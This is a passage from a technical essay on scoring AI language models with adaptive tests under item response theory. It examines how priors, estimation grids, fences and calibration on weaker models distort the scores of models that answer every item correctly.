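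Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk tested fences on simulated multistage tests, which adapt after each block of items instead of after each item. They used 159 mathematics items from TIMSS 2015, an international study of school achievement, in blocks of 5, 10, 15 or 20, and simulated 5,000 examinees for each of two ability distributions. Estimates with fences were more accurate than plain maximum likelihood in every condition. The largest root mean square error under maximum likelihood was 6.02 logits, with two stages, five-item blocks and abilities spread evenly from −3 to 3. Errors with fences were much smaller and close to those of a Bayesian estimate. An infinite score would have made the average error infinite, so the software must have substituted a finite value, and part of the 6.02 probably reflects that choice. The evenly spread abilities also end at 3, below the upper fence in the typical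 setup, so this part of the simulation includes no examinee beyond the fence.

In *Precision of Warm's Weighted Likelihood Estimates for a Polytomous Model*, Wang and Wang (2001) tested Warm's method on simulated adaptive tests with partial-credit items. Warm's weighted estimate was more accurate than maximum likelihood when the test had a fixed length. Both estimates had less bias but larger standard errors than two Bayesian estimates, and the average overall errors of the four methods did not differ significantly. The rule for ending the test affected accuracy more than the size of the item bank did.

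Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, calculated the bias exactly, using all 33.6 million possible answer patterns on a test of 25 Rasch items spaced 0.2 logits apart. Warm's correction worked over the whole range of imperfect scores, from about −4 to 4 logits, and never exceeded 0.23 logits, less than half a standard error. But Linacre gave perfect scores the value for 24.7 passes and left them uncorrected, so his calculation doesn't test Warm's estimate for an all-correct record.

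*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports a real case in which 298 of 1,000 examinees answered all five items on a test correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, maximum likelihood put all 298 at 1.000, while two Bayesian estimates put them at 0.749 and 0.666. The paper advises against reporting the maximum-likelihood value as a level of ability and recommends flagging such records. For a language model, the flag could appear with the lower bound and the difficulties of the items the model passed.

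### Item selection past the end of the bank

An adaptive test uses its current estimate to choose the next item, so the method used to make an infinite estimate finite also affects which items the model is given. If the estimate stays infinite, every item provides zero information and the program has no basis for choosing. A finite estimate lets the program choose, but even the best available item may provide little information.

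In a Rasch bank, the most informative item is always the one whose difficulty is closest to the ability estimate. Once the estimate is above the hardest item in the bank, the program gives the hardest unused item each time. Passing these items still raises the score. After ten passes at b = 2, ten more at b = 1 raise Warm's estimate from 5.04 to 5.34, even though a model at 5.04 would be expected to pass nearly all of the second ten.

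If a model answers every item correctly, the standard error of Warm's estimate stays above 1.41, so a stopping rule with a target such as 0.3 never ends the test. The test continues until it reaches its maximum length or has used every item in the bank.

Under the two-parameter model, the program can turn to easy items while hard ones are still unused. Take an easy, flat item with a = 0.5 and b = 0, and a hard, steep one with a = 2 and b = 2:

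| Current ability estimate | Information from the easy, flat item | Information from the hard, steep item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.420 |
| 6 | 0.0113 | 0.0013 |

The hard item gives about eleven times as much information as the easy one at an ability estimate of 3, but only about an eighth as much at 6. The two give equal information at about 4.6. When the estimate is far above an item's difficulty, the item's information shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−aθ), so an item with lower discrimination a loses information more slowly and eventually gives more than any item with higher discrimination.

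A fixed top score can trigger this switch right away. If the program replaces an infinite estimate with 6, the first correct answer sends the estimate to 6, and the next item may be the easy, flat one. This choice is sensible under the model's formula, because an examinee at θ = 6 still has about a 5% chance of failing that item and almost no chance of failing the steep one. But if an AI model has passed ten of the steep items and then fails the flat one, its maximum-likelihood estimate drops from infinity to 3.9.

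### Stepping upward until the first failure

Testers have long had to handle all-correct records, because even an average examinee often answers the first few questions of an adaptive test correctly. *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) notes that the maximum-likelihood equation has no solution at that stage and calls for a separate procedure to estimate ability until one exists.

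A simple procedure raises the estimate by a fixed step after each pass and switches to maximum likelihood after the first failure. If the estimate starts at 0 and the step is 0.5, a model that keeps passing gets items with difficulties of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. This works well for a model at θ = 1, which will probably fail one of them. The TestDesign software has an optional limit of this kind, which keeps the new estimate within 0.5 logits of the starting value.

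If the hardest item in the bank has difficulty b = 2 and the model keeps passing, the estimate keeps rising even though no harder items support it. It is just half the number of passes, so it reaches 6 after 12 passes and 10 after 20. The stepped value can guide the choice of items early in a test, but it makes no sense as a final score.

*Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* describes another common arrangement, which uses a Bayesian estimate for the early items and maximum likelihood for the final score. If the model passes every item, its final score is infinite, which is the problem the Bayesian estimate was meant to avoid. Zheng and colleagues used a Bayesian estimate with a standard normal prior throughout their medical test, so o1 would have had a finite score even if it had passed every item.

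## How a prior pulls a strong model's score down

A Bayesian score stays finite because it combines the answers with a *prior*, a distribution of ability that the tester assumes before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the answers gives the *posterior*, which describes how plausible each ability is given both. The tester can report the ability at which the posterior peaks, called the *posterior mode*, or the posterior's average, called the *posterior mean* (also known as the expected a posteriori, or EAP, estimate). The mode is closely related to the maximum likelihood estimate, and *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (Samejima, 1969) covers both in the same chapter.

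### The mode of an all-correct record

Take a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. For a model that has passed n Rasch items, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

ln σ(θ − b₁) + … + ln σ(θ − bₙ) − θ²/(2τ²)

Each of the first n terms has slope 1 − p, where p is the chance of passing that item. The last term has slope −θ/τ². At the peak the slopes cancel, so

(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ) = θ/τ²

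The left side is the expected number of failures for a model of ability θ. It falls toward zero as θ rises, while the right side keeps growing, so the two sides are equal at exactly one finite value of θ.

For the ten items with b = 2 and a standard normal prior (τ = 1), the posterior mode satisfies 10(1 − p) = θ, where p is the chance of a pass. The solution is θ = 2.90, where p = 0.711. The posterior mean is nearly the same, 2.94. Both are well below the new model's true ability of 6.

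The answers alone are enough to reject this score. A model at 2.90 would pass all ten items only 3.3% of the time, so 2.90 falls below the 95% lower bound of 3.05. Further passes raise the score, but it fits the answers even less well. Forty passes give a mode of 4.15, and a model at 4.15 would pass all forty only 1.2% of the time. The mode reaches 6 after 334 consecutive passes, which a model with a true ability of 6 would achieve about once in 430 attempts.

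When all the items are equally difficult, the solution depends on n and τ only through the product nτ². Doubling the prior's standard deviation therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the number of passes, so ten passes with τ = 2 also give 4.15. Ten passes with τ = 3 give 4.86.

### Why the stated error misleads

The standard error of the mode combines the test information at the estimate with the prior's precision, 1/τ². At 2.90, the ten items give an information of 2.06 and the prior adds 1, so the standard error is 1/√3.06, or 0.57. The tester would report 2.90 ± 0.57 for a model whose ability is more than five standard errors higher.

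By lowering the estimate, the prior also makes the test look more precise than it is. The formula evaluates the items at 2.90, where they would be fairly informative, but the model is at 6, where their total information is 0.18. For equally difficult Rasch items, the condition for the mode makes the information at the mode exactly pθ/τ², so the figure of 2.06 also depends heavily on the prior. The 1 that the prior adds is only as reliable as the assumption that the model comes from the prior's population.

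The standard error in ATLAS, as Li and colleagues define it, leaves out the prior's precision and uses only the information at the current posterior mean. On the ten items, this standard error would be 0.70 logits, still far below the 2.4 logits calculated from the information at θ = 6.

Zheng and colleagues showed this effect by simulating 3,600 examinees with abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5 and scoring them with a standard normal prior. Tests that stopped at a stated error of 0.5 had a root mean square error of 0.72. At that stated error, the prior supplies about a quarter of the total precision, so it pulls scores roughly a quarter of the way to zero, or about 0.75 logits for an examinee at 3.

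The prior also can't separate strong models from one another. A model affects its posterior only through its answers, so models with abilities of 5, 7 and 20 that pass all ten items get the same score, 2.90. Under the standard normal prior, an ability above 6 has a probability of about one in a billion before the test. Passing all ten items raises that probability roughly 3,000-fold, to three in a million.

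### The grid as a second prior

The posterior mean is an integral over all abilities, which software usually approximates with a sum over a finite grid. Abilities beyond the last grid point get zero probability, whatever the prior. catR's documentation page *EAP ability estimation (dichotomous and polytomous IRT models)* gives a default of 33 points from −4 to 4. Jaloto's *EAP estimation* uses 40 points over the same range, and Seewoo Li's *adaptive_test* uses 121 points from −6 to 6. The new model at θ = 6 is outside the first two grids and at the last point of the third.

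With a standard normal prior the grid hardly matters for the ten items, because the prior has already made high abilities so improbable. Ending the grid at 4 lowers the posterior mean from 2.94 to 2.89. It matters a lot once the tester widens the prior:

| Upper end of the grid | Posterior mean, prior SD 1 | Posterior mean, prior SD 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.89 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 4.67 |
| no limit | 2.94 | 5.43 |

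Widening the prior without also widening the grid loses most of the benefit. The fungible package's *Compute eap trait estimates for FMP and FUP models* lists this combination as its default, with a prior variance of 2, which is wider than usual, and a grid from −4 to 4. For the ten Rasch items, the grid would lower the posterior mean from 3.66 to 3.36.

A long run of passes can also make the stated error much too small. Suppose a model passes 200 items of difficulty b = 2, and the software computes both the score and its error on a grid that ends at 4. Nearly all of the posterior is then at the last grid point, so the score is 4.00 and the stated error is less than 0.03, even if the model's ability is 8.

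Estimates that need no integral can run into a similar limit. catR's *Ability estimation (dichotomous and polytomous models)* describes a default search range of −4 to 4 for maximum likelihood, the posterior mode and Warm's weighted likelihood, partly meant to avoid infinite estimates. For the ten items, this range would reduce both Warm's estimate of 5.04 and the wider prior's mode of 4.86 to 4. In catIrt's *Estimate Ability in IRT Models*, the default range is −6 to 6 for all estimators. Li's function instead returns infinity for maximum likelihood on an all-correct record, which is hard to mistake for a measurement.

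Priors and limits can also enter at calibration. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) selects grading criteria for open-ended answers and treats each criterion as an item, producing a fixed bank rather than an adaptive test. It fits the items with a standard normal prior on 41 ability values from −4 to 4, so no system can count as stronger than 4 while the software estimates how hard the criteria are. It also uses a prior on discrimination, centred on 1, because a criterion that separates the systems perfectly would otherwise get an unlimited discrimination. But constraints on the slope do not always lower strong models' scores. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, used a penalty on the slope that raised them.

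### What the current tests use

| Test | Estimate | Prior on ability | Grid or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Benchmarking, Hofmann and colleagues | posterior mode | main text gives no mean or width | none given in the main text |
| ATLAS, Li and colleagues | posterior mean for the adaptive test, weighted likelihood for the full bank | main text gives no mean or width | none given in the main text |
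| Medical examination, Zheng and colleagues | posterior mean for both | normal, mean 0, SD 1 | none given; they ran their simulations in catR, whose default is −4 to 4 |

Readers need all of these settings to work out how far the prior lowered a strong model's score. The settings matter little for a model that fails a fair share of its items, because its answers limit the estimate from both above and below. If a model answers every item correctly, only the settings limit the estimate from above.

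ATLAS scores the adaptive test with the posterior mean and the full bank with weighted likelihood. Li and colleagues say that weighted likelihood becomes unstable with extreme answer patterns, which are common early in an adaptive test, and that the posterior mean is steadier there. They prefer weighted likelihood for the full bank because it is less biased across a wide range of abilities. When they compare the two scores, any shrinkage of the adaptive one therefore counts as error, which makes the comparison stricter than one in which the same prior shrinks both scores.

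### The case for shrinkage

A score of about 2.9 is the best guess if the tester knows only that the model comes from a population whose abilities follow the standard normal distribution and that it passed all ten items. Suppose a million models from that population took the test. About 285 would pass every item, and their average ability would be 2.94, the posterior mean. Most would be moderately strong models that got somewhat lucky, and almost certainly none would be near 6.

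"Best" here means the smallest squared error, averaged over the population. The simplest version of the argument assumes that an observed score equals true ability plus a random error of constant variance. Call the variance of ability s² and that of the error e². The reliability of the test is then ρ = s²/(s² + e²), and Mislevy (1993), in *Formulas for Bayesian Ability Estimates*, gives the Bayesian estimate as a weighted average:

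estimate = ρ × observed score + (1 − ρ) × population mean

Over the population, the observed score has an average squared error of e² and the weighted average has one of ρe², so shrinkage always reduces the average squared error.

It doesn't help everyone in it. For an examinee at distance d from the population mean, the expected squared error of the weighted average is

ρ²e² + (1 − ρ)²d²

The shrunken score's expected squared error is smaller than the raw score's, e², only if d² is less than 2s² + e². With s = e = 1, d must be below 1.73. Shrinkage therefore reduces the expected squared error for about 92% of a normal population and increases it for the other 8%. At d = 6, the expected squared error is 9.25 with shrinkage and 1 without it.

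It therefore matters a great deal whether the tested model is a random draw from the prior's population. A newly released frontier model is far from a random draw. Its developer built it to beat the calibration models, and the evaluator picked it because it is new. Its status as a recent flagship is strong evidence about its ability, and a prior centred on the old models leaves this evidence out.

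The prior must also have the right mean and spread. Zheng and colleagues justify theirs as the ability distribution of the population used to calibrate the bank, which was medical students, but they tested language models. Of the 38 models, 34 scored above the average student on the full bank, and the models' abilities had a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.77. A prior with those values would suit this group better, though it would still center the next model's expected ability on the average of earlier models.

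Squared error also treats an estimate two logits too low as being as bad as one two logits too high. Someone checking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold will probably not weigh these errors equally. Averaging over a population makes sense for a tester who scores thousands of models and wants to be right about most of them, but it's less clear why it should matter to a tester with only one model.

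I therefore don't think shrinkage is always a mistake. Its premises are roughly true for the thousands of fine-tuned variants on a public leaderboard. They also do little harm in the first few steps of a test, when the estimate is only used to choose the next item. But they fail for the final score of a model that is being tested because it may be stronger than all the others.

### What a correlation can't detect

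Simulation studies can miss the problem if they use the wrong statistic. McBride and Weiss (1976), in *Some Properties of a Bayesian Adaptive Ability Testing Strategy*, ran four simulation studies of R. J. Owen's Bayesian procedure, which updates a normal distribution of ability after every answer. They pointed out that earlier studies had concentrated on the correlation between scores and simulated ability in a normal population. That correlation is close to useless for detecting shrinkage, because multiplying every score by 0.7 leaves it unchanged, and a normal population contains few examinees far enough from the mean for shrinkage to distort their scores much.

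Mislevy's formulas show how the scoring method affects the spread of scores, which a correlation does not measure. The variance of the Bayesian estimates is ρs², which understates the true spread of ability, while the variance of the raw scores is s² + e², which overstates it. A tester who plots the Bayesian estimates against release date will therefore tend to see gaps between models that are smaller than the true gaps.

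Zheng and colleagues' data contain a modern example. For comparison with the adaptive test, they also scored each model on the same number of randomly chosen questions, averaging over 100 runs. These scores correlated highly with the full-bank scores, but they averaged 0.130 logits too low and were noticeably too low for the strongest models. o1 ranked first on the full bank but third on the random questions.

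The prior accounts for a bias of about this size. The questions have an average discrimination of 1.01 and difficulties close to zero, so a random test of the lengths used has an information of about 6 for both weak and strong models. The prior adds 1, a seventh of the total, and should pull scores about a seventh of the way to zero. The average full-bank ability is 1.02, so the predicted bias is roughly −0.15.

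On the adaptive test, a stated error of 0.316 means the prior supplies about a tenth of the precision, which should lower the score of a model above 2 logits by about 0.2. Yet the eight strongest models all scored higher on the adaptive test than on the full bank, with o1 at 2.42 instead of 2.25. This is probably because the formula underpredicts how well these models do on the questions the program selects for them. Those questions should be harder on average, but o1 passed 90.4% of them, almost the same as its 90.7% on the whole bank. The prior can therefore lower an adaptive score while the underprediction raises it, and we can learn little about either effect from their sum.

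### Wider and heavier-tailed priors

The obvious remedy is to weaken the prior. The scores below are for the same all-correct records and assume no grid or search limit. They are posterior modes, except in the row for the Jeffreys mean.

| Prior | Ten passes at b = 2 | Stated error | Forty passes at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, SD 1 | 2.90 | 0.57 | 4.15 |
| Normal, SD 2 | 4.15 | 0.92 | 5.36 |
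| Normal, SD 3 | 4.86 | 1.27 | 6.07 |
| Normal, SD 4 | 5.36 | 1.61 | 6.57 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 5.27 | 1.86 | 6.95 |
| Jeffreys, mode | 5.04 | 1.52 | 6.39 |
| Jeffreys, mean | 6.27 | 2.24 | 7.65 |

Widening the normal prior removes the conflict with the data. All the scores below the first row are above the 95% lower bounds of 3.05 and 4.55, and the stated errors better reflect the uncertainty. But the tester has to choose the width, and an all-correct record gives no basis for preferring a standard deviation of 2 or 4. Going from 2 to 4 moves the ten-item score by 1.2 logits.

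A flat prior still affects the score, though less visibly, through the choice of its limits. If all abilities between −4 and 4 are equally likely beforehand, the ten passes give a posterior mean of 3.56. With limits of −6 and 6, it is 4.97. Without limits, the posterior mean doesn't exist, because the likelihood levels off at 1 as ability increases instead of falling toward 0.

The case for a heavy-tailed prior, such as the Cauchy distribution, is more principled. The downward pull of a normal prior is θ/τ², so it is strongest on the models furthest above the prior's centre. The pull of a Cauchy prior is 2θ/(1 + θ²), which fades at high abilities. A tester can thus keep the prior centred on the calibration models and still allow for an occasional model far above them. If the bank later gains items that the model sometimes fails, those failures will largely determine the score.

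When a model answers every item correctly, the upper tail of the posterior has the same shape as that of the prior. With a Cauchy prior, that tail is so heavy that the posterior mean is infinite, so the tester has to report the mode or the median. Software that computes the posterior on a grid may still return a finite mean, depending on the grid.

The Jeffreys prior, which serves as the weight in Warm's method, has no width to choose. The mode of the resulting posterior equals Warm's estimate under the two-parameter model, as catR notes, but not under the three-parameter model that ATLAS uses. On the ten items, the posterior mean is 6.27, which is 1.2 logits higher than the mode. It is close to the true ability of 6 only by coincidence, since a model with an ability of 4 and the same record would also get 6.27.

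### Priors centred on the trend

If the fault of the usual prior is that it ignores what we know about new models, the tester could put that knowledge in. One way is to fit a line to the abilities of earlier models by release date and centre the prior on the line's value for the new model. With the centre at μ, the condition for the mode becomes

(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ) = (θ − μ)/τ²

For ten passes at b = 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, a prior centre of 3 gives a score of 4.10, a centre of 5 gives 5.34 and a centre of 7 gives 7.06. A higher centre is reasonable as a forecast, and better than assuming that the next frontier model resembles the average old one. It could also help in choosing the first items. But the higher the centre, the less the answers change the score. With a centre of 7, they raise it by 0.06 logits.

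The score is misleading when someone uses it to measure the trend. Suppose the line predicts 7, but progress has stalled and the new model is actually at 5. It still has a 62% chance of passing all ten items, and if it does, its score is 7.06. On a plot of score against release date, it falls almost exactly on the line and seems to confirm it. If progress had instead sped up and the model were at 9, it would almost certainly pass all ten items and get the same 7.06. The next forecast would include this point, making the line look better supported.

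A tester who wants to study the trend should fit it directly to the answers, without first turning each record into a score. The ten passes then play the same role as a patient who is still alive at the end of a medical study does in a survival analysis. They are evidence against any trend line that puts the model much below 3, but they barely distinguish between lines that put it at 5, 7 or 9.

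## Whether the scale holds above the models that set it

A score of 6 is meaningful only if the scale still works at 6, even though the calibration models may end at about 2.5. The usual argument that it does starts from the item response formula. An item's curve depends on the item's own parameters and on the ability of whoever answers it, and the formula accepts any ability. Once old models have supplied the item parameters, a tester can therefore place a new model anywhere on the line, including above every old one. This argument needs four premises:

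- The response curve keeps its shape, so the formula also gives the right pass rates at abilities that no calibration model had.
- One dimension is enough to describe the models.
- Items keep their relative difficulty when a new kind of model answers them.
- Enough items remain informative at the new model's ability.

The premise about information fails first, as the ten items with b = 2 showed. The other premises determine whether the score is right, and collecting more answers can't fix a wrong scale.

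### What Rasch's invariance guarantees

Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of a pass are θ − b. If two models answer the same item, their log-odds differ by

(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂

The item's difficulty cancels out, so the comparison between the models doesn't depend on which item the tester chose. Likewise, a comparison between two items doesn't depend on which models answered them. Rasch called this property *specific objectivity*.

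Suppose one item has difficulty b = 1 and another has b = 2. Among models that pass exactly one of them, the odds of having passed the easier item are exp(2 − 1), or about 2.7 to 1, which means about 73% passed the easier one. These odds are the same for weak and strong models, so a distance between two items estimated from weak models also applies to strong ones.

Under the Rasch formula, the estimated difference in difficulty between two items doesn't depend systematically on the ability of the models that took them. This holds only if the formula fits the data, which has to be tested separately. Even then, the estimate can be imprecise, because only models that pass exactly one of the two items provide evidence about which is harder. If the items have difficulties of 1 and 2, a model with ability θ = 1.5 has a 53% chance of passing exactly one, but a model at θ = 6 has only a 2.4% chance,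 so very strong models provide almost no evidence.

The two-parameter model gives up part of the guarantee. The difference in log-odds between two models becomes a(θ₁ − θ₂), which varies from item to item. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models still have a common ordering, since the one with the higher ability has the better chance on every item. But which of two items is harder can depend on the model's ability. In the earlier example of a flat item with a = 0.5 and b = 0 and a steep one with a = 2 and b = 2, a model at θ = 2 passes the flat item 73% of the time and the steep one 50% of the time. At θ = 4, the figures are 88% and 98%. The steep item becomes the easier one above θ = 2.67, and if every calibration model is below that point, the calibration data contain no direct test of the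 reversal.

A tester can check the scale for problems by calibrating the items twice, once on the weaker half of the calibration models and once on the stronger half. Under the Rasch model, the two sets of difficulties should differ only by a constant shift, apart from sampling error. Under the two-parameter model, they may also differ by a constant scaling factor, because the scale's unit is arbitrary, like its zero point. Items that depart far from this pattern have already changed in relative difficulty within the calibrated range, so they are poor choices for measuring models above it.

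### The shape of the curve

Two formulas can agree closely over the range of the calibration data and still give very different ability estimates above it. Suppose a four-option question has discrimination a = 1, difficulty b = 2 and a guessing floor of 0.25. A tester who fits a two-parameter curve, which has no floor, to the same pass rates at θ = 0 and θ = 2 gets a = 0.59 and b = 1.13. Between those two abilities, the curves never differ by more than three percentage points, which is too little to notice with a hundred calibration models. But if a new model passes 49 of 50 such questions, its estimated ability is 5.6 with the floor and 7.7 without it.

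The two curves are easier to tell apart at the bottom of the scale. At θ = −2, one gives a pass rate of 26% and the other 14%. The answers of very weak models can therefore affect a very strong model's position on the scale.

Within the calibrated range, neither formula is clearly better. Li and colleagues compared the three-parameter model in ATLAS with a two-parameter version. At the strictest stopping threshold, the two-parameter version's ability estimates were slightly closer to those from the full bank on four of the five benchmarks, but it needed 1.4 to 2.8 times as many items there. The three-parameter model was closer on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with an average error of 0.064 compared with 0.078. It also predicted raw accuracy better on three benchmarks and worse on two. Li and colleagues caution that a language model's floor may reflect answer habits, prompting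 conventions or memorized answers instead of guessing. Newer models may not share those habits.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) reports even smaller differences between formulas in predicting an AI model's accuracy on unseen questions from a benchmark it had partly answered. After 128 items, the average error was 3.52 percentage points with a one-parameter formula, 3.41 with a two-parameter formula and 3.38 with a formula that uses several abilities. Each formula was paired with the item-selection rule that suited it best, so these differences don't come from the formulas alone. If three formulas predict almost equally well inside the calibrated range, their accuracy there gives little reason to trust any one of them far outside it.

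A tester can check part of the premise directly, because the strongest calibration models are several logits above the easiest items. Under the Rasch model, a model at θ = 2 should fail items at b = −2 about 1.8% of the time. If the observed failure rate is close to that, the upper part of the logistic curve fits easy items, and the tester only has to assume that hard items behave the same way. There is some reason to doubt that assumption, because o1 had an unexpectedly high pass rate on the questions the adaptive program selected from Zheng and colleagues' medical examination.

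### One dimension or several

Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. A single factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance, and up to three factors were larger than random data of the same size would normally produce. They then used a few of an AI model's answers to predict its accuracy on tasks it had not attempted. After 16 items, a statistical model with several abilities predicted about as well as one with a single ability, but after 128 items the one with several abilities had lower error on every task.

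The 70% figure describes a group that ranges from models with half a billion parameters to large commercial ones. In such a group, most of the variance comes from the gap between weak and strong models. If we keep only the strongest, the general factor explains a smaller share of the variance. For example, if its variance fell to a tenth while the rest stayed the same, its share would drop from 70% to 19%. A single dimension that summarizes the calibration models well can therefore be a poor guide to how models above them differ from each other.

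A single ability scale can hide a decline on one benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues fitted one scale across all six of their benchmarks and used it to follow Amber-6.7B, an open model that becomes less truthful during training. Its estimated ability rose while its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. Hofmann and colleagues therefore use a separate scale for each benchmark. Within a benchmark, using two to five dimensions instead of one did not consistently improve the fit.

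The premise is thus fairly safe for a single benchmark and models like those in the calibration set, but less safe for an item bank that mixes skills. If two skills improved together in all earlier models, the calibration data can't show which of them an item requires. For a new model that has improved in only one, some items will be much easier than their listed difficulty and others no easier than before.

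### Whether items keep their relative difficulty

Both the Rasch and the two-parameter model require the more able of two AI models to have a better chance of answering every item correctly. Luo and colleagues looked for departures from this pattern in the answers of 1,348 open models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, differ by only seven correct answers over the whole set, but OpenBuddy is better on adjective order and Smaug is better on logical deduction with three objects.

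Some reversals have nothing to do with the skill the test is meant to measure. Two variants of Mistral 7B differ by four correct answers on 250 questions about humorous edits to names. One does about 30 percentage points better when the correct option is A, and the other does about 35 points better when it is C.

To describe such patterns, Luo and colleagues add a distance to the Rasch formula. Each model and each item gets a position on a two-dimensional map, and the log-odds of a pass become

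overall model effect + item easiness − distance between model and item

On the map, questions about following directions split into two clusters, the 145 whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes". The split was stronger when the evaluator scored the models' choice of a letter than when it scored the full text of each option, so part of the interaction comes from the scoring method. The interaction can still change the results a lot. Two models were only 14 correct answers apart, but removing the estimated effect of the answer categories moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

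Luo and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate the pattern, and all the models were available for calibration. Even so, the pairs show that relative difficulty varies between models of similar strength, size and even ancestry. Much of this variation averages out over thousands of items, but less of it does in an adaptive test of 40 items, especially at the top of the bank, where the program has few items to choose from. If the hardest items all come from one task and a new model has an advantage of one logit on that task, its estimated ability will be one logit too high.

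A new kind of model may also need a new testing procedure. Many leaderboards score the probability a model assigns to each answer option. But some reasoning models produce a chain of intermediate steps first, and some commercial models don't disclose probabilities, so an evaluator has to score the final answer instead. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined both kinds of results for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, and found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two procedures. They used the same item parameters for both groups of models, which assumes that the items work the same way for both. If a tester calibrates an item bank with one procedure and scores a frontier model with the other, the result reflects both the model's strength and the change of procedure.

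The evidence on new model families is more encouraging. Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on ARC without any of the 321 models derived from Mixtral, which routes each word through a few of its many subnetworks. The average error in these models' estimated ability was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random split, but it was slightly lower than the random split's at the two looser stopping thresholds. A new architecture alone added little error, but this test doesn't isolate models stronger than the calibration set.

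### Small and related sets of calibration models

An error in an item's parameters can have little effect on ability estimates inside the calibrated range and a large effect above it. Suppose calibration overestimates the discrimination of a set of items by 20%, making a = 1.2 when the true value is 1. The ability estimate will be too low by an average of 0.17 logits for a model one logit above the items, and by 0.67 logits for a model four logits above them. Adding items reduces the random error of a short test, but it doesn't reduce this bias if the new items' discriminations are overestimated by the same proportion.

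Such errors are likely when there are few calibration models. Takayama and Shimizu stress that the precision of item parameters depends mainly on the number of distinct models, which is often small compared with the number of items. Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add an independent examinee, so Wang and colleagues' nine models provide only nine examinees. Models with a common ancestor are not fully independent, so a leaderboard with thousands of entries may contain much less information than its size suggests.

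Takayama and Shimizu cite simulations in which item response estimates were less reliable when samples were small or abilities were not normally distributed. Li and colleagues removed the weakest 0.1% of models from their data, partly to bring the distribution closer to normal, but kept the strongest models. There are few of these, and they provide most of the information about the hardest items.

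Li and colleagues also measured how well several published item response models fit their own data. ATLAS had an acceptable or good fit on all five benchmarks. TinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that estimates up to 15 abilities from only 395 AI models, had misfit values in the hundreds, where anything above 0.10 counts as poor. A good fit doesn't prove that the scale holds for stronger AI models, because the statistic only compares the formula with the answers of those already in the data.

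### Calibrating on weak models and testing on strong ones

The most direct way to test the premises together is to leave the strongest models out of calibration and then predict their scores. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) did this in an appendix to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, using seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. On each benchmark, they ranked the models by true accuracy, drew 30 source models from the weakest 50% or the weakest 70%, and tested each method on the top 30%. Each method predicted a new model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from that model's answers to 10% of the questions.

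The methods choose and use their questions in different ways:

- mRMR+ selects questions that are informative about the total score but overlap little with one another. It then predicts accuracy with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. mRMR++ also takes pairs of questions into account.
- Search+ and Search++ try 10,000 random subsets and keep the one whose regression works best on source models set aside for checking.
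- Anchor Points groups questions that the source models answered alike, picks one from each group and weights it by the size of the group.
- gp-IRT combines a weighted average of this kind with the prediction of an item response model.
- Random takes the plain average over a random sample of questions and ignores the source models.
- AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, also starts from a random sample but corrects its average.

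The table gives error in percentage points of accuracy, both as root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight, and as mean absolute error (MAE). In the ordinary setting, the source and test models span a similar range of strength.

| Method | RMSE, ordinary | RMSE, weakest 50% | RMSE, weakest 70% | MAE, ordinary | MAE, weakest 50% | MAE, weakest 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
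| mRMR++ | 1.93 | 11.36 | 8.58 | 1.54 | 10.54 | 7.58 |
| mRMR+ | 2.22 | 12.17 | 9.14 | 1.79 | 11.35 | 8.13 |
| Search+ | 2.48 | 11.32 | 8.35 | 1.93 | 10.46 | 7.36 |
| Search++ | 2.31 | 11.18 | 8.51 | 1.86 | 10.38 | 7.59 |
| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 4.28 | 4.10 | 1.85 | 3.67 | 3.43 |
| Anchor Points | 4.88 | 11.69 | 10.11 | 3.77 | 9.04 | 7.52 |
| Random | 3.54 | 3.82 | 3.84 | 2.80 | 3.12 | 3.15 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.57 | 3.52 | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.85 |

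mRMR++ is the best method in the ordinary setting, with little more than half the error of a random sample. With source models from the weaker half, its error is three times that of the random sample. The random sample beats every method except AIPW in both extrapolation settings, and its confidence interval overlaps with AIPW's.

The methods also became much worse at ranking the strong models. The next table shows two rank correlations between predicted and true accuracy, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

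| Method | Kendall, ordinary | Kendall, weakest 50% | Kendall, weakest 70% | Spearman, ordinary | Spearman, weakest 50% | Spearman, weakest 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| mRMR+ | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Search+ | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Search++ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| gp-IRT | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
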